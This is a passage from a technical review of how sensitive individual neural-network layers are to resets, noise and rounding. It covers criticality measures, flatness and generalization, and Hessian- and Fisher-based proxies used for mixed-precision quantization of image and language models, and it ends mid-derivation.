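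In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) measured the spectral norm of the change in each layer's weights in a ResNet18 and found no difference between critical and other layers. The singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, also looked alike. This is unsurprising, because the damage from resetting a layer also depends on the direction of the change.

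### Resetting several layers together

Layers that are ambient, meaning each can be reset alone without much harm, usually can't all be reset together. In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers and a final classifier, Zhang and colleagues could reset any single layer after the first, but resetting all five of those layers at once clearly damaged the network. Resetting two of every three layers worked slightly better. Resetting every other layer worked well, so about half the layers could be reset at once.

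ResNets on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. ResNet18 tolerated a joint reset of all blocks except the first of each stage fairly well, but deeper ResNets did not, so a count of ambient layers overstates how many layers can be reset together. The deeper networks did better when only every other block was reset. A trained layer next to a reset one may be able to absorb part of the error, though the experiments don't test this.

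Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets in which these blocks kept their random starting weights. With 46 of its 50 blocks frozen, ResNet152 had an error of 9.17% on CIFAR-10, only 0.63 percentage points above the fully trained network. The network can therefore work with random weights in those blocks if the others learn to compensate from the start of training. Normal training doesn't require such compensation, and the blocks come to depend on one another.

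Removing the blocks gave 9.23% error on CIFAR-10 for all three deep ResNets, because the same four blocks remain in each. On ImageNet, removal gave 41.50% error, much worse than the 35.75% of ResNet152 with frozen blocks. Random blocks were therefore useful there, perhaps because they still combine the incoming signals in new ways. ResNet50, however, did worse with frozen blocks (44.36%) than without them.

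### The same architecture trained in fifty ways

Zhang and colleagues thought one could usually identify the ambient layers from the architecture alone. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested fifty ResNet-50 classifiers with identical architectures, trained on ImageNet with different methods. They re-randomized single layers instead of whole blocks, did not reset the batch normalization layers, and averaged three random draws. Their score for a layer is the cosine distance between the network's probabilities before and after the reset, averaged over 10,000 images, so it also reflects changes that leave the predicted class the same.

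No layer was ambient in all fifty networks. One convolution late in the third stage scored 36% on average, but 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that mixes training photos with other pictures. The very first convolution and the final classifier were critical in every network, as were most of the first convolutions in each stage.

Training on images altered to fool the network raised the average score, and stronger alterations raised it more, mainly in the first two stages. Networks trained with three methods that learn from unlabeled images (DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV) had many ambient layers in the last three stages, while those trained with a fourth, SimCLRv2, had none. Some scores are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 45% for a few layers in particular networks. The smaller units and the more sensitive score may also explain part of the disagreement with the earlier results.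 Even so, the architecture determines whether a layer is ambient for only a few layers.

For language models, one version of the test resets layers to their weights before fine-tuning instead of to random values. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reset groups of neighbouring layers in five models, each fine-tuned on five data sets, and measured how much the test loss rose. Which layers were critical depended on the model before fine-tuning, not on the data set used to fine-tune it. This doesn't contradict the ResNet-50 results, which compare networks that followed different training paths from random weights.

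### Module criticality

Calling a layer critical or ambient is a yes-or-no judgement about a single point, the starting weights. Chatterji and colleagues replaced it with a number that also takes account of the region between the start and the end of training. They call each weight matrix or convolution a module. For one module, they consider the weights

W(α) = (1 − α) W₀ + α W

which run in a straight line from the starting weights at α = 0 to the trained weights at α = 1. At each point on the line, they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of the module and leave the other modules as trained. The module's criticality is

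μ = min α² ‖W − W₀‖² / σ²

where the minimum covers all values of α and σ between 0 and 1 for which the average error on the training data stays at or below a limit ε. A module has low criticality if it moved little, if it can go most of the way back, or if it tolerates a lot of noise.

For example, suppose a module moved a distance of 10 in training. At its trained weights it tolerates noise of 0.05, which gives 100 / 0.0025 = 40,000. Halfway back it tolerates 0.1, which gives 25 / 0.01 = 2,500. At α = 0.2 it tolerates only 0.02, which gives 4 / 0.0004 = 10,000. The criticality is therefore at most 2,500, the lowest of these three values. If the error stays low when a module is reset to its starting weights with a little noise added, its criticality is zero.

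The noise has the same scale σ for every weight, but the ratio is fairly robust to rescaling a layer. Multiplying the layer's starting and trained weights by ten multiplies the distance and the tolerable noise by ten, so the ratio doesn't change unless σ reaches its limit of 1.

In ResNet18, Chatterji and colleagues reset each convolution separately and found a few critical ones, such as the second convolution in the first block of stage 2. Most of the others, called ambient, could be reset without much harm. The pattern was similar with a different training algorithm and a different way of choosing the starting weights. Error rose steadily as a module's weights were moved back toward their starting values, whether or not the module was critical. A wide valley of low loss connected the trained and starting weights of an ambient module, but for a critical module the valley narrowed or the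 loss rose before the path reached the starting weights.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, changed the definition. They made the noise proportional to the norm of the weight matrix, followed the path training had taken as well as the straight line, and began from the saved weights with the best validation accuracy instead of the final ones. They trained networks to read chest X-rays, starting from either random weights or weights trained on ImageNet. The valleys became narrower from the input towards the output, which they relate to earlier findings that early layers learn general features and later ones specialize. The first convolution was still critical in the plain reset test, so the two tests can give different results for the same layer.

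### From criticality to a bound on test error

Chatterji and colleagues wanted to know why some architectures generalize better than others, that is, why they have a smaller gap between training and test error. They add up the criticalities of all modules and argue that networks with a lower total generalize better. The argument uses a PAC-Bayesian bound, which works as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a Gaussian distribution of networks centred on the starting weights.
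2. After training, choose a second Gaussian centred on the weights moved back towards the start, with standard deviation σ for each module.
3. The average test error of networks drawn from the second distribution is at most their average training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the two distributions. That difference depends on α²‖W − W₀‖²/σ² for each module.

For the trained network itself, this leads to

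test error ≤ ε + √[(μ′/4 + log(m/δ) + c) / (m − 1)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of training examples and c stands for minor terms.

The result in step 3 covers the noisy, moved-back networks. Applying it to the trained network requires assuming that the trained network's test error is no higher than theirs. Chatterji and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this holds for almost any realistic data and any network trained by the usual methods. The assumption would fail for a network so badly overfitted that moving its weights back towards their starting values lowers its test error.

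The quantity μ′ in the bound also differs from the sum of the module criticalities, because computing it involves moving and perturbing all the modules at once instead of one at a time with the others intact. Resetting several layers together often hurts performance even when resetting each one alone doesn't, so μ′ is probably larger than the sum.

The bound's numerical value is also too loose to be useful. ResNet18 had a total criticality of 220,000 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. With this total in place of μ′, the square root alone is about 1.05, which would allow an error above 100%. The actual gap between training and test error was 4.6%.

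The measure did better at ranking networks. Across nine image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, its agreement with the true ranking by generalization was τ = 0.55, against 0.42 for the next best measure and −0.33 for the product of the layers' spectral norms. On CIFAR-100 it was again 0.55, and the next best was 0.33. However, part of this success comes from two fully connected networks that were easy to rank, because their generalization gaps were 26% and 30% while the others were all below 9%. Among the seven convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the published scores give τ = 0.33.

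The measure failed on networks that differ only in width. Chatterji and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, each with twice as many channels as the last. As the networks got wider, the generalization gap fell from 6.27% to 2.88%, but total criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. It therefore ranked the networks in exactly the wrong order (τ = −1), as did all the other measures they tried.

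### Does low sensitivity mean good generalization?

The criticality bound draws on the older idea that solutions in flat regions of the loss generalize better than solutions in sharp ones. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that the weights of a network in a flat region can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler. Another argument is that if small changes to the weights don't alter any predictions, the boundaries between classes must lie well away from the training examples. In experiments, training with small batches has also led to flatter solutions with better test accuracy than training with large ones.

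In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) looked for solutions that break this rule. They trained the same network on different amounts of MNIST data, from 60 images to all 60,000. Then they compared the trained networks on the loss from the 60 images alone, which all the networks fit well. They estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each solution by measuring how far they could move in 500 random directions, scaled to the norm of each filter, before the loss passed 0.1.

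The network trained on 60 images sat in a larger, flatter region than the one trained on 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. The result was the same on CIFAR-10. The volume estimate has known weaknesses because it depends mostly on the direction in which the network can move furthest. But on MNIST, most comparisons based on the average or shortest distance agreed with it.

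The sharper network had a thousand times more data, so the comparison is little help in choosing between solutions trained on the same data. Fan and colleagues largely accept this. When they kept the data fixed and varied the batch size, flatter solutions had better test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep the loss low even at the worst nearby weights, also gave larger low-loss regions and modest gains in accuracy. Adding as few as 3% mislabelled images to the training set made solutions sharper and worse. They conclude that most sharp solutions generalize badly, but a few generalize better than any flat one, and ordinary training finds those few only when it has more data.

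In one experiment that doesn't depend on extra data, a network learned addition modulo 97 (addition on a clock with 97 hours) from a third of all possible sums. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, its training loss hardly changed, but its test accuracy rose greatly and the low-loss region shrank steadily. Other researchers have found that networks trained this way end up with a simple method that uses the cyclic structure of the problem. A simple solution can therefore be sharp, which undermines the argument from short descriptions.

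Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, kept the data, the starting weights and the order of the images fixed and varied the training method. They used two measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. One is relative flatness, which they computed only for the final weight matrix. The other is the Fisher–Rao norm, which uses the slope of the loss in the direction of the weights themselves. In both, a higher value means a sharper solution. These are their averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 over ten runs:

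| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Image augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The flattest network was the least accurate, and the sharpest was the most accurate. The differences are too large to be noise, but the training accuracies suggest another explanation for part of them. The baseline fits every training image, probably with high confidence, and Andriushchenko and colleagues pointed out that confidence alone can make a solution look flatter under adaptive sharpness. Augmentation randomly rotates and crops the training images, which prevents a perfect fit, so both measures may rise for reasons that have little to do with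 generalization. Using SAM alone still produced a sharper and more accurate network at 100% training accuracy, though its training loss may also have differed.

A smaller experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They trained networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. A tight boundary requires precise weights whether or not it is the right boundary. Networks trained on random labels were also sharper, so sharpness can accompany memorization as well as good generalization.

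The opposite pattern also occurs. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no level of sharpness is best for every task and that it is still unclear how training method, sharpness and accuracy are causally linked.

Some researchers defend flatness by improving how they measure it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distance between weights with one based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. This answers the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues, but it doesn't by itself answer the results in the table, because the measures used there also account for rescaling. *Flat Minima and Generalization*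 (2025) shows that even with convex losses, which have no separate valleys, flat solutions and solutions found with SAM can generalize poorly. These results are theoretical and don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

The fifty ResNet-50 classifiers offer the most direct evidence for layer resets, since they share an architecture and a training set. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each network's accuracy with its average score across layers. The rank correlation was −0.46, so networks with more critical layers tended to be less accurate. When networks trained on images altered to fool them were excluded, the correlation was −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with at most fifty networks.

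## Estimating the ranking without perturbing every layer

A direct test needs one evaluation for every combination of layer, perturbation size and random draw. The graph-network experiment tested three layers with five sizes and eight draws, which took 120 evaluations. The language model Mistral-7B has 224 weight matrices in its 32 blocks, so testing each matrix with the same sizes and draws would take 8,960 evaluations of a model with seven billion weights.

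Smaller units require even more evaluations. *ScaleBITS* divides the weight matrices of Gemma2-9B, another language model, into tiles of 64 by 64 weights, which gives about 2.2 million tiles, too many to test separately. A proxy replaces these evaluations with a quantity that can be computed in only a few passes through the network, usually for all layers at once.

### Weight size, gradient and their product

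The proxy that takes the least compute is the size of a layer's weights, for example their average absolute value. It needs no data, but it doesn't reflect what later layers do with the layer's output.

The gradient does take account of the later layers. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope for every weight. A researcher can use the slope of either the loss or the network's output, and the choice matters for a trained network because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. *HAWQ* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the parabola y = ½ax². Its slope at x = 0 is zero for every a, but the curve rises a hundred times faster for a = 100 than for a = 1.

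A third proxy multiplies each weight by its slope. This estimates the effect of changing every weight by the same percentage, whereas the slope alone estimates the effect of changing every weight by the same amount.

The earlier network f = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, shows how much these proxies can differ.

| Quantity | w₁ | w₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.1 | 10 | w₂ |
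| Slope of the loss | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Slope of the output | 10 | 0.1 | w₁ |
| Weight × slope of the output | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Curvature of the loss | 100 | 0.01 | w₁ |
| Direct test, adding 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0000005 | w₁ |
| Direct test, adding 1% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | neither |

The rankings by output slope and by curvature match the absolute test, and the ranking by weight times slope matches the relative test. Ranking by weight size reverses the order from the absolute test. A proxy can therefore match one direct test but not another on the same network.

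### Fisher information

Another proxy comes from the Fisher information matrix, which appeared earlier in a measure of sharpness. If p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for input x, the matrix is

I = average of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the network's own predictions. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed predictions is about ½ δ·Iδ. This is the curvature term of the loss formula with I in place of the Hessian, and it has no gradient term. Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022), in *FIT*, point out that the Fisher approach therefore also applies to networks that have not reached a minimum.

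In practice they use the empirical Fisher matrix, which replaces the drawn answers with the correct ones. Its trace is easy to compute:

trace = (1/N) Σ ‖gradient of the loss on example i‖²

The empirical Fisher trace squares each example's slope before averaging over examples. If the slopes for two examples are +3 and −3, the average slope is 0, but the average squared slope is 9. The trace can therefore pick out sensitive layers at a minimum, where the gradients of different examples cancel. It fails when a network fits every example perfectly. In the two-weight network, it is zero for both weights, although the true Fisher information (treating the target as the output plus noise of variance 1) is 100 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂.

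Those two values equal the curvatures in the table. More generally, according to *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026), the Fisher matrix equals the expected Hessian if the network's probabilities are correct and the average covers the whole population of examples. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Usefully, the Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, whereas an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal can have negative entries. *BayesQ* (2025), a method for storing networks at low precision, replaces those entries with a tiny positive number.

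Zandonati and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher and Hessian traces of four image classifiers had nearly the same profile across blocks, apart from a constant factor in one network. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* compared a Fisher score with the measured loss from rounding the weights and activations of a vision transformer. The correlation was high, at 0.88, but layers with similar scores could still be ranked in the wrong order.

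### Top eigenvalue or trace

Two numbers can summarize a layer's Hessian. The largest eigenvalue sets the worst-case rise in loss, and the trace sets the average rise under random noise, as the earlier formulas for a minimum show. Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *HAWQ-V2*, explain why the largest eigenvalue can mislead with two functions:

F₁ = 100x² + y²

F₂ = 100x² + 99y²

The eigenvalues are 200 and 2 for F₁, and 200 and 198 for F₂. The largest eigenvalue is the same, but the traces are 202 and 398. Moving x by 0.1 raises either function by 1, while moving y by 0.1 raises F₁ by 0.01 and F₂ by 0.99. An attacker who chooses the most harmful direction can therefore raise both functions equally, but noise that is as likely to move y as x raises F₂ almost twice as much on average.

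### Hutchinson's estimator

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and Hutchinson's method estimates it without computing the matrix. For one layer it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the layer's weights on a batch of examples.
2. Draw a random vector z with one entry per weight, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Compute the single number g·z.
4. Differentiate g·z with respect to the weights, which gives the vector Hz.
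5. Compute z·Hz and store it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random vectors and average the results.

The method works because

z·Hz = Σ Hᵢᵢzᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where the second sum covers all pairs of different weights. Every zᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is always exactly the trace. Each zᵢzⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the second sum averages to zero.

For example, the Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has trace 5. There are four possible random vectors z, and the last two columns give each weight's share of z·Hz.

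| z | Hz | z·Hz | Share of weight 1 | Share of weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−4, −3) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The shares average to 3 and 2, the two diagonal entries. A researcher can therefore estimate a separate trace for every layer from one set of random vectors for the whole network, by adding up the shares of each layer's weights. Qian, Li and Crews (2020), in *Channel-wise Hessian Aware Trace-Weighted Quantization of Neural Networks*, estimate a trace for each output channel by setting the rest of the random vector to zero. In ResNet18, the channel traces differed by a factor of up to about a thousand. They also varied a lot within single layers, which a single trace per layer doesn't show.

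The variance of a single estimate is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. In this example, that is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which matches the table, since every estimate is 2 away from 5. Averaging 16 estimates reduces the typical error to 0.5. If the entries of z came from a normal distribution, the variance would be 30, because zᵢ² would also vary. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) also notes the advantage of ±1 entries.

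Estimating the trace of a real Hessian takes more care than this example. *BayesQ* reports that 8 to 32 random vectors are enough for its purposes. For HAWQ-V2, Dong and colleagues used 50 vectors and found that the estimate stabilized with more than 512 images. Computing the traces for all 54 blocks of ResNet50 took 30 minutes on four graphics processors.

The Fisher trace takes much less computation to estimate than the Hessian trace because it needs no second derivative. On ResNet-18, Zandonati and colleagues measured a variance of 0.15 for the Fisher estimate and 1.09 for the Hessian estimate, and each Hessian step took about four times as long. With lower variance and faster steps, the Fisher estimate reached the same precision about 28 times faster on ResNet-18 and about 890 times faster on MobileNet-V2.

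### Giving sensitive layers more bits

Engineers use these proxies mainly for quantization. A weight with b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so rounding a layer to 3 bits means choosing eight values, usually evenly spaced, and moving each weight to the nearest one. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a layer eight times smaller. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing between values, which roughly quadruples the squared rounding error.

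Giving every layer the same number of bits wastes memory on robust layers and damages sensitive ones. Mixed precision gives sensitive layers more bits, but choosing 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits for each of 50 layers allows 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible assignments.

HAWQ, the first of the two methods from Dong and colleagues, narrows the choice with the largest Hessian eigenvalue λ of each block. Power iteration finds λ at a cost of about 20 backward passes. HAWQ then ranks the blocks by λ/n, where n is the number of weights, and gives higher-ranked blocks at least as many bits as lower-ranked ones. Dividing by n is a compromise with memory, since extra bits cost more in a large block. After rounding, HAWQ retrains the network one block at a time, starting with the block that has the highest value of

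λ ‖Q(W) − W‖²

where Q(W) is the rounded version of W. In the image classifier ResNet20, this score for one block was 0.29 at 8 bits, 84.8 at 4 bits and 2,056 at 2 bits. Another block scored about a tenth as much at every width. The growth comes almost entirely from the spacing of the rounded values, so the score ranks the blocks in the same order at every width.

To test the ranking, Dong and colleagues reversed it for the image classifier Inception-V3, so that the blocks with the highest λ/n got the fewest bits. After 50 epochs of retraining, the reversed version reached 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The normal version reached about 74.3%, even though it was much smaller. This is good evidence that the ranking is informative, but many other rankings would also do better than the reversed one.

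HAWQ-V2 replaces λ/n with the average trace, tr(H)/n. This follows the earlier formula for noise of equal total norm, in which the average rise in loss at a minimum is proportional to tr(H)/n. Dong and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that the rounding error has an equal component along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors, an assumption that real rounding errors don't meet. The score for a layer is

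Ω = tr(H)/n × ‖Q(W) − W‖²

For example, a layer with an average trace of 0.02 and a squared rounding error of 5 scores 0.1. A layer with an average trace of 0.005 and a squared rounding error of 40 scores 0.2, so it gains more from extra bits even though its loss surface is flatter.

Under the rule that a layer with a higher average trace never gets fewer bits, the assignments for ResNet50 fall from 10³⁰ to about 23,000. HAWQ-V2 computes the total of Ω over all layers for each of these and picks the lowest total for the desired model size. HAWQ left this last choice to the engineer. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, with each pair of compressed models at almost the same size:

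| Network | Full precision | HAWQ | HAWQ-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 77.45% | 75.52% | 75.68% |
| ResNet50 | 77.39% | 75.48% | 75.76% |
| SqueezeNext | 69.38% | 68.02% | 68.38% |

The gains of 0.16 to 0.36 points are small, and Dong and colleagues give no error bars. They also changed both the score and how they chose the bits, so the table doesn't show how much the trace contributes. All the figures were measured after retraining, which repairs some of the damage from a poor ranking. *Mixed Precision Post Training Quantization of Neural Networks with Sensitivity Guided Search* (2023) uses the Hessian trace to guide a search over precisions for already trained networks.

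### Shortcuts for language models

Second derivatives take a lot of computation for models with billions of weights, so many methods for language models use only each layer's inputs. *KronQ* (2026) points out that the query, key and value matrices of a transformer block all multiply the same input, so a score based only on the input is identical for all three. *KronQ* multiplies the input part of the score by a second factor, computed from the gradients at the layer's output, so the three matrices can get different scores.

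*ScaleBITS* derives the same two factors for a single weight. For the weight that connects input j to output i, the estimated change in loss is

|gᵢ| × |xⱼ| × |ΔWᵢⱼ|

where xⱼ is the input signal, gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and ΔWᵢⱼ is the rounding error. The first two factors correspond to the two reasons for fragility in the bound from Tsai and colleagues.

The weights at which the gradient is computed also affect the ranking. *ScaleBITS* compared two gradient-based estimates with measured changes in loss for the layers of Gemma2-9B. Gradients computed at the original weights didn't give a meaningful ranking. Gradients computed after rounding the whole model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the changes. The second estimate did better partly because the rounded model isn't at a minimum, so the gradient term dominates. But the direct test also started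 from the rounded model and restored one layer at a time. A proxy should therefore use the same starting point as the test it replaces, and gradients at the original weights may still predict the effect of rounding one layer in an otherwise intact model.

### How often a proxy finds the exact ranking

Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly compared ten proxies with direct tests on thousands of small networks. In *SAFER* (2023), they define the importance of layer l as

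−average of ‖f_ε(x) − f(x)‖

over test inputs x, where f is the original network and f_ε is the network with layer l perturbed. Because of the minus sign, the most important layer has the lowest value. The proxies had to predict this ranking from 256 unlabelled examples.

The networks had two to six layers or blocks and learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, which almost all of them did perfectly. The perturbations were of three types, each at a range of strengths:

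- setting a random share of the values to zero, as in pruning
- adding Gaussian noise to every value, which resembles rounding
- adding a large amount to a random share of the values, which resembles flipped bits in memory

Yvinec and colleagues applied the proxies to the weights, and in plain networks also to the activations. For each proxy, they used the largest value in each layer, which worked slightly better than the average. A proxy succeeded only if it ranked every layer correctly. The table gives the percentage of successes for perturbed weights, as a range over the three types of noise. The last column shows the result for the best of the ten proxies for each type of noise.

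| Network | Weight size | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25–42 | 60–76 | 60–76 | 60–76 |
| Skip connections | 23–46 | 30–47 | 32–43 | 71–77 |
| Skip connections, blocks randomly dropped in training | 20–42 | 21–42 | 17–42 | 42–53 |
| Transformer | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 14–22 |

The gradient here is the slope of the network's output, so it doesn't vanish when the loss is near zero. It works well for plain networks but improves little on weight size for networks with skip connections. The best proxies for those networks were GradCAM++, which combines several powers of the gradient, and the variance of the gradient when the weights receive a little noise. The last column reports the best proxy, picked after the results were known, so it makes the proxies look better than they are.

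The scores are hard to compare between architectures because an exact ranking is much harder to guess when there are more layers. If the number of layers is equally likely to be anything from two to six, random guessing succeeds about 14% of the time. If the test ranks the separate matrices of a transformer, of which there are at least six per block, guessing almost never succeeds, and 22% would be a respectable score. A proxy that swapped two layers with nearly equal sensitivity would also count as a complete failure, whereas a rank correlation would have shown how close the failures were.

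Yvinec and colleagues then used the rankings on real image classifiers. For an average of 4 bits in ResNet-50, they gave 3 bits to the least important third of the layers, 4 to the middle third and 5 to the most important third. They also tried an average of 6 bits, and combined each ranking with existing methods for rounding the weights. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, where the original network reaches 75.00%:

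| Rounding method | Average bits | Same bits everywhere | Weight size | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFQ | 6 | 73.90% | 73.28% | 74.64% | 74.72% |
| SQuant | 6 | 74.60% | 74.46% | 74.78% | 74.86% |
| PowerQuant | 4 | 63.41% | 41.43% | 69.89% | 70.98% |
| AdaRound | 4 | 73.98% | 71.96% | 74.05% | 74.26% |

Ranking by weight size was worse than using no ranking. Ranking by gradient helped with every rounding method, but by only 0.07 points with AdaRound, so a good rounding method leaves little for the ranking to improve. The average bit width is over layers, not weights, so the mixed-precision models may differ in size from the uniform ones.

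In a pruning experiment, 20% of the units of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 were removed without retraining. One proxy determined how much to remove from each layer, and another determined which units to remove. Averaged over the proxies used to select units, accuracy was 46% when weight size set the amount removed from each layer and 63% when the gradient did.

The last experiment flipped random bits in ResNet-50 while it was running. A standard protection against such hardware faults is to compute each layer twice and compare the results, which doubles the work. Checking only the 17 most important of the 52 layers kept the loss of accuracy below 1%. Weight times gradient was among the best proxies, and the plain gradient was the worst, although it had done well for quantization. A flipped bit can change a number enormously, and the gradient at the original value is a poor guide to the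 effect of such a large change.

### A trace that worked for attention and failed for the MLP

In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (September 2026), HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues compared the Hessian trace with a direct test on transformers. They computed the trace from a separate loss for each block. For the attention part, this loss measures how far the rounded block's attention output and attention pattern (how much each token draws from the others) are from the originals. They estimated one trace per block with ten random vectors, multiplied it by the squared rounding error, and chose between 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 bits for each block under a fixed budget.

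The direct test rounded one layer at a time to each width and measured the KL divergence at the model's output, which required loading the model about 73 times. The same allocation procedure then used these measurements in place of the trace scores. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Its perplexity without rounding is 24.36.

| Part rounded | Average bits | Same bits everywhere | Trace | Direct test |
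|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | 38.35 | 86.36 | 45.36 |
| Attention | 3.5 | – | 28.32 | 28.61 |
| Attention | 4.5 | – | 26.20 | 25.87 |
| Attention | 6 | – | 25.05 | 25.11 |
| MLP | 3 | 53.71 | 120.70 | 46.15 |
| MLP | 3.5 | – | 40.12 | 28.54 |
| MLP | 4 | 26.23 | 27.46 | 26.23 |

For attention with at least 3.5 bits, the trace and the direct test differed by only 0.17 on average over four budgets. At 4 bits, both gave every block 4 bits, so their results had to match. Over the other three budgets, they differed by 0.23 on average, and the trace did better at two of them.

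At 3 bits the trace did badly even for attention, and the direct test also did worse than uniform rounding. With an average of 3 bits, any uneven allocation must put at least one block at 2 bits. Rounding all the attention matrices to 2 bits raises perplexity to 5,138, so a single block at that width can do great damage. Both methods add up separate scores for each block, and neither sum predicted how bad the combined result would be. Resets had the same problem, since layers that could be reset one at a time without much harm often failed when reset together.

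The trace failed more clearly on the MLP. At 3 bits, the direct test produced an allocation that beat uniform rounding, while the trace produced one that was more than twice as bad. The gap was even larger when HosseinpourFardi and colleagues chose the rounded values using ordinary web text instead of Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 601 for the trace and 54 for uniform rounding. At 4 bits, the trace's allocation was worse than uniform rounding even though it used no width below 3 bits, so damage from 2-bit blocks can't fully explain the trace's poor results.

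The trace went wrong in how it divided bits between layers. At fractional budgets, the direct test gave all twelve blocks the same allocation, with more bits for the first MLP matrix, which expands the signal, than for the second, which shrinks it again. At an average of 3.5 bits, the first matrix got 4 bits and the second got 3. The trace was computed for both matrices together, so they shared one value and only their rounding errors could separate them. The trace also rose by a factor of 4.5 towards the last block, so it moved bits from early blocks to late ones, whereas the direct test did not. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues suggest that signals grow with depth and that this growth raised the trace without making the later blocks more sensitive.

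One experiment tested how much a matrix's role matters by rounding all seven matrices in every block of Mistral-7B. A simple rule adjusted the number of bits by a fixed amount for each type of matrix, giving more to the two MLP matrices that expand the signal and fewer to the one that shrinks it. At an average of 4.5 bits per weight, the rule reached a perplexity of 6.97, compared with 7.25 for allocating bits by the trace and 6.64 without rounding. At 3.5 bits, the rule put most of the shrinking matrices at 2 bits, and perplexity rose to 32.3, compared with 8.6 for the trace.

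A second version of the experiment fixed two of the obvious weaknesses by setting a minimum width of 3 bits and estimating a separate trace for each matrix, using the shares of z·Hz described above with 30 random vectors.

| Average bits | Trace per matrix | Role rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.88 |
| 4.5 | 7.16 | 6.93 |

The role rule still did better than the trace-based allocation at 4.5 bits, so sharing one trace within a block wasn't the only problem. The four attention matrices had about 85% of the typical trace in a block but only 19% of the weights, and the trace-based allocation gave the query and key matrices more than 7 bits each. The loss used to compute the trace mainly measures changes in attention, so it is most sensitive to the attention matrices. HAWQ-V2 uses the trace of the network's own loss, which this experiment doesn't test.

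The evidence for the role rule is also weaker than the comparison with the trace suggests. In the second experiment, giving every matrix 4 bits produced a perplexity of 6.938, almost the same as the rule's 6.933 at 4.5 bits, and made the model smaller. The rule's adjustments came from GPT-2's MLP, and HosseinpourFardi and colleagues didn't tune them for Mistral, so other adjustments may work better there. All the results come from a single random seed, and the Mistral perplexities from only 32 short passages of text. The gap between 46 and 121 for GPT-2's MLP is probably too large to be due to the seed. However, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the trace's rise with depth exceeds the noise in their estimates.

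## Why fragility sits where it does

A change to one layer's weights reaches the output only through the layers after it. The usual explanation for fragile early layers is that more layers follow them, and each one amplifies the error. This explanation is incomplete because later layers can also shrink the error, and because the same relative change in a layer's weights creates a larger error in some layers than in others.

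### A bound on amplification

Tsai and colleagues trace the error through a three-layer ReLU network when each weight in the first matrix, W₁, changes by at most ε.

1. Every output of W₁ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it changes by at most ε‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the inputs' absolute values.
2. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so it doesn't increase the error.
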